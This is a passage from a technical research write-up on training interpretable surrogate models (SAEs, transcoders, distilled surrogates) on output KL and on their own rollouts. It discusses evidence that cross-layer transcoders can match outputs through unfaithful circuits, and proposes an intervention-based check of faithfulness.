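The decay may be milder for interpretable surrogates. Liu and colleagues compared students and teachers from different base models with a pair whose teacher was produced by further training the student's base model. In the related pair, the teacher assigned high probability to the student's tokens throughout training. A surrogate shares even more with its original, though one with several nats of extra loss would lose much of that benefit. Closeness can also make training less stable. When Liu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-1.7B, performance rose and then declined, which they attribute to the small difference left for the student to learn. Stopping early, based on rollouts from held-out prompts, guards against this.

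### Training interpretable parts on the output

Interpretability researchers already train surrogates on output KL, but the main examples use fixed text. In 2024, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which learn from output KL as well as reconstruction error. Karvonen (2025) reports in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that training this way takes roughly four times the computation. Karvonen first trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M on reconstruction error alone, then added output KL for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the loss increase from splicing in the SAE by 20% to 50%.

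Most of that gain came from correcting a simple, shared error. A very small change to the SAE (a rank-2 matrix update) gave more than half of the improvement, and combining several correction methods added little. Better output did not reliably make the SAE's features more useful. On a set of interpretability benchmarks, some SAEs got better at isolating a single concept but worse at removing an unwanted association from a classifier.

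*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and trains small changes to the language model around it, again on output KL over fixed text. This reduced the increase in loss from inserting the SAE by 30% to 55%. With seven SAEs inserted at once, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. The surrogate is more capable, but the training also changes parts that are supposed to match the original model, so the surrogate's features may explain an altered model.

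Hu and colleagues came closest to training on generated text when they trained their adapters on about 380 million tokens generated by QwQ-32B, the original for their larger surrogate. Neither surrogate needed training on its own rollouts to produce long, coherent text. So a researcher should first try training on the original's text, and train on the surrogate's rollouts only if the excess error remains.

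The same loop can be used on SAEs, transcoders or decomposed weights. Running the original model on the surrogate's rollout produces the original's activations at every layer as well as its output, so a researcher can train the surrogate to match both with little extra computation. Dropping the activation targets would be risky. Karvonen notes that training on KL alone tends to worsen reconstruction, because different sets of activations can lead to the same output.

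### The right output by a different route

A surrogate can reproduce every output of a network and still misrepresent how the network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a small hand-built network. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a ≠ b and c ≠ d both hold. Its first layer tests each condition, and its second layer combines the results.

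A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. But the real network no longer gets the right answer when the second layer's only neuron is removed, so it does rely on the step the transcoder skipped. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept both steps.

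The cause is the sparsity penalty, which rises with each active feature but rises little when an active feature writes to more layers. Under the usual penalty, one feature that writes equally strongly to four layers is penalised twice as much as a feature that writes to one, while four separate features are penalised four times as much. Training therefore favours early features that skip intermediate steps.

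It is less certain that this happens in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model completes a software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs, which also affected the model's predictions on an invented licence. The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism behind this completion. A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for language.

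More text could not have exposed the fault in the toy network, because the transcoder already gave the right output on every possible input. On-policy training helps only with shortcuts that fail in the contexts the surrogate reaches. If two mechanisms give the same outputs in all those contexts, this training does not favor the real one. It could even make the problem worse by rewarding parts that cancel one another's errors, as the transcoders in Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment had learned to do.

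The choice of replacement part also affects this risk. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests SAEs and transcoders on MLPs whose true features are known. An SAE that reconstructs the MLP's output could have represented those features exactly, but the average similarity between each true output direction and the closest one it found was only 0.37 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders, which predict the output from the MLP's input, did better on every measure.

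Hu and colleagues' bridging loss is a partial safeguard during training, because it requires surrogate layers to work alongside original ones. Each layer of a 28-layer model can come from either the surrogate or the original, which gives 2²⁸ mixtures, about 270 million. The bridging loss covers only those that switch between the two models once. Even a surrogate that works in all 2²⁸ mixtures could compute a layer's output differently from the original.

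A more direct check is to remove a direction from the activations at the same layer of the surrogate and the original, let both generate, and compare how their behaviour changes, both before and after the on-policy training. Training the surrogate for the same number of steps on the original's text provides a control. If on-policy training brings the surrogate's rollouts closer to the original's but makes its responses to interventions less similar, it has made the surrogate a better imitation of the original but a worse explanation of it.
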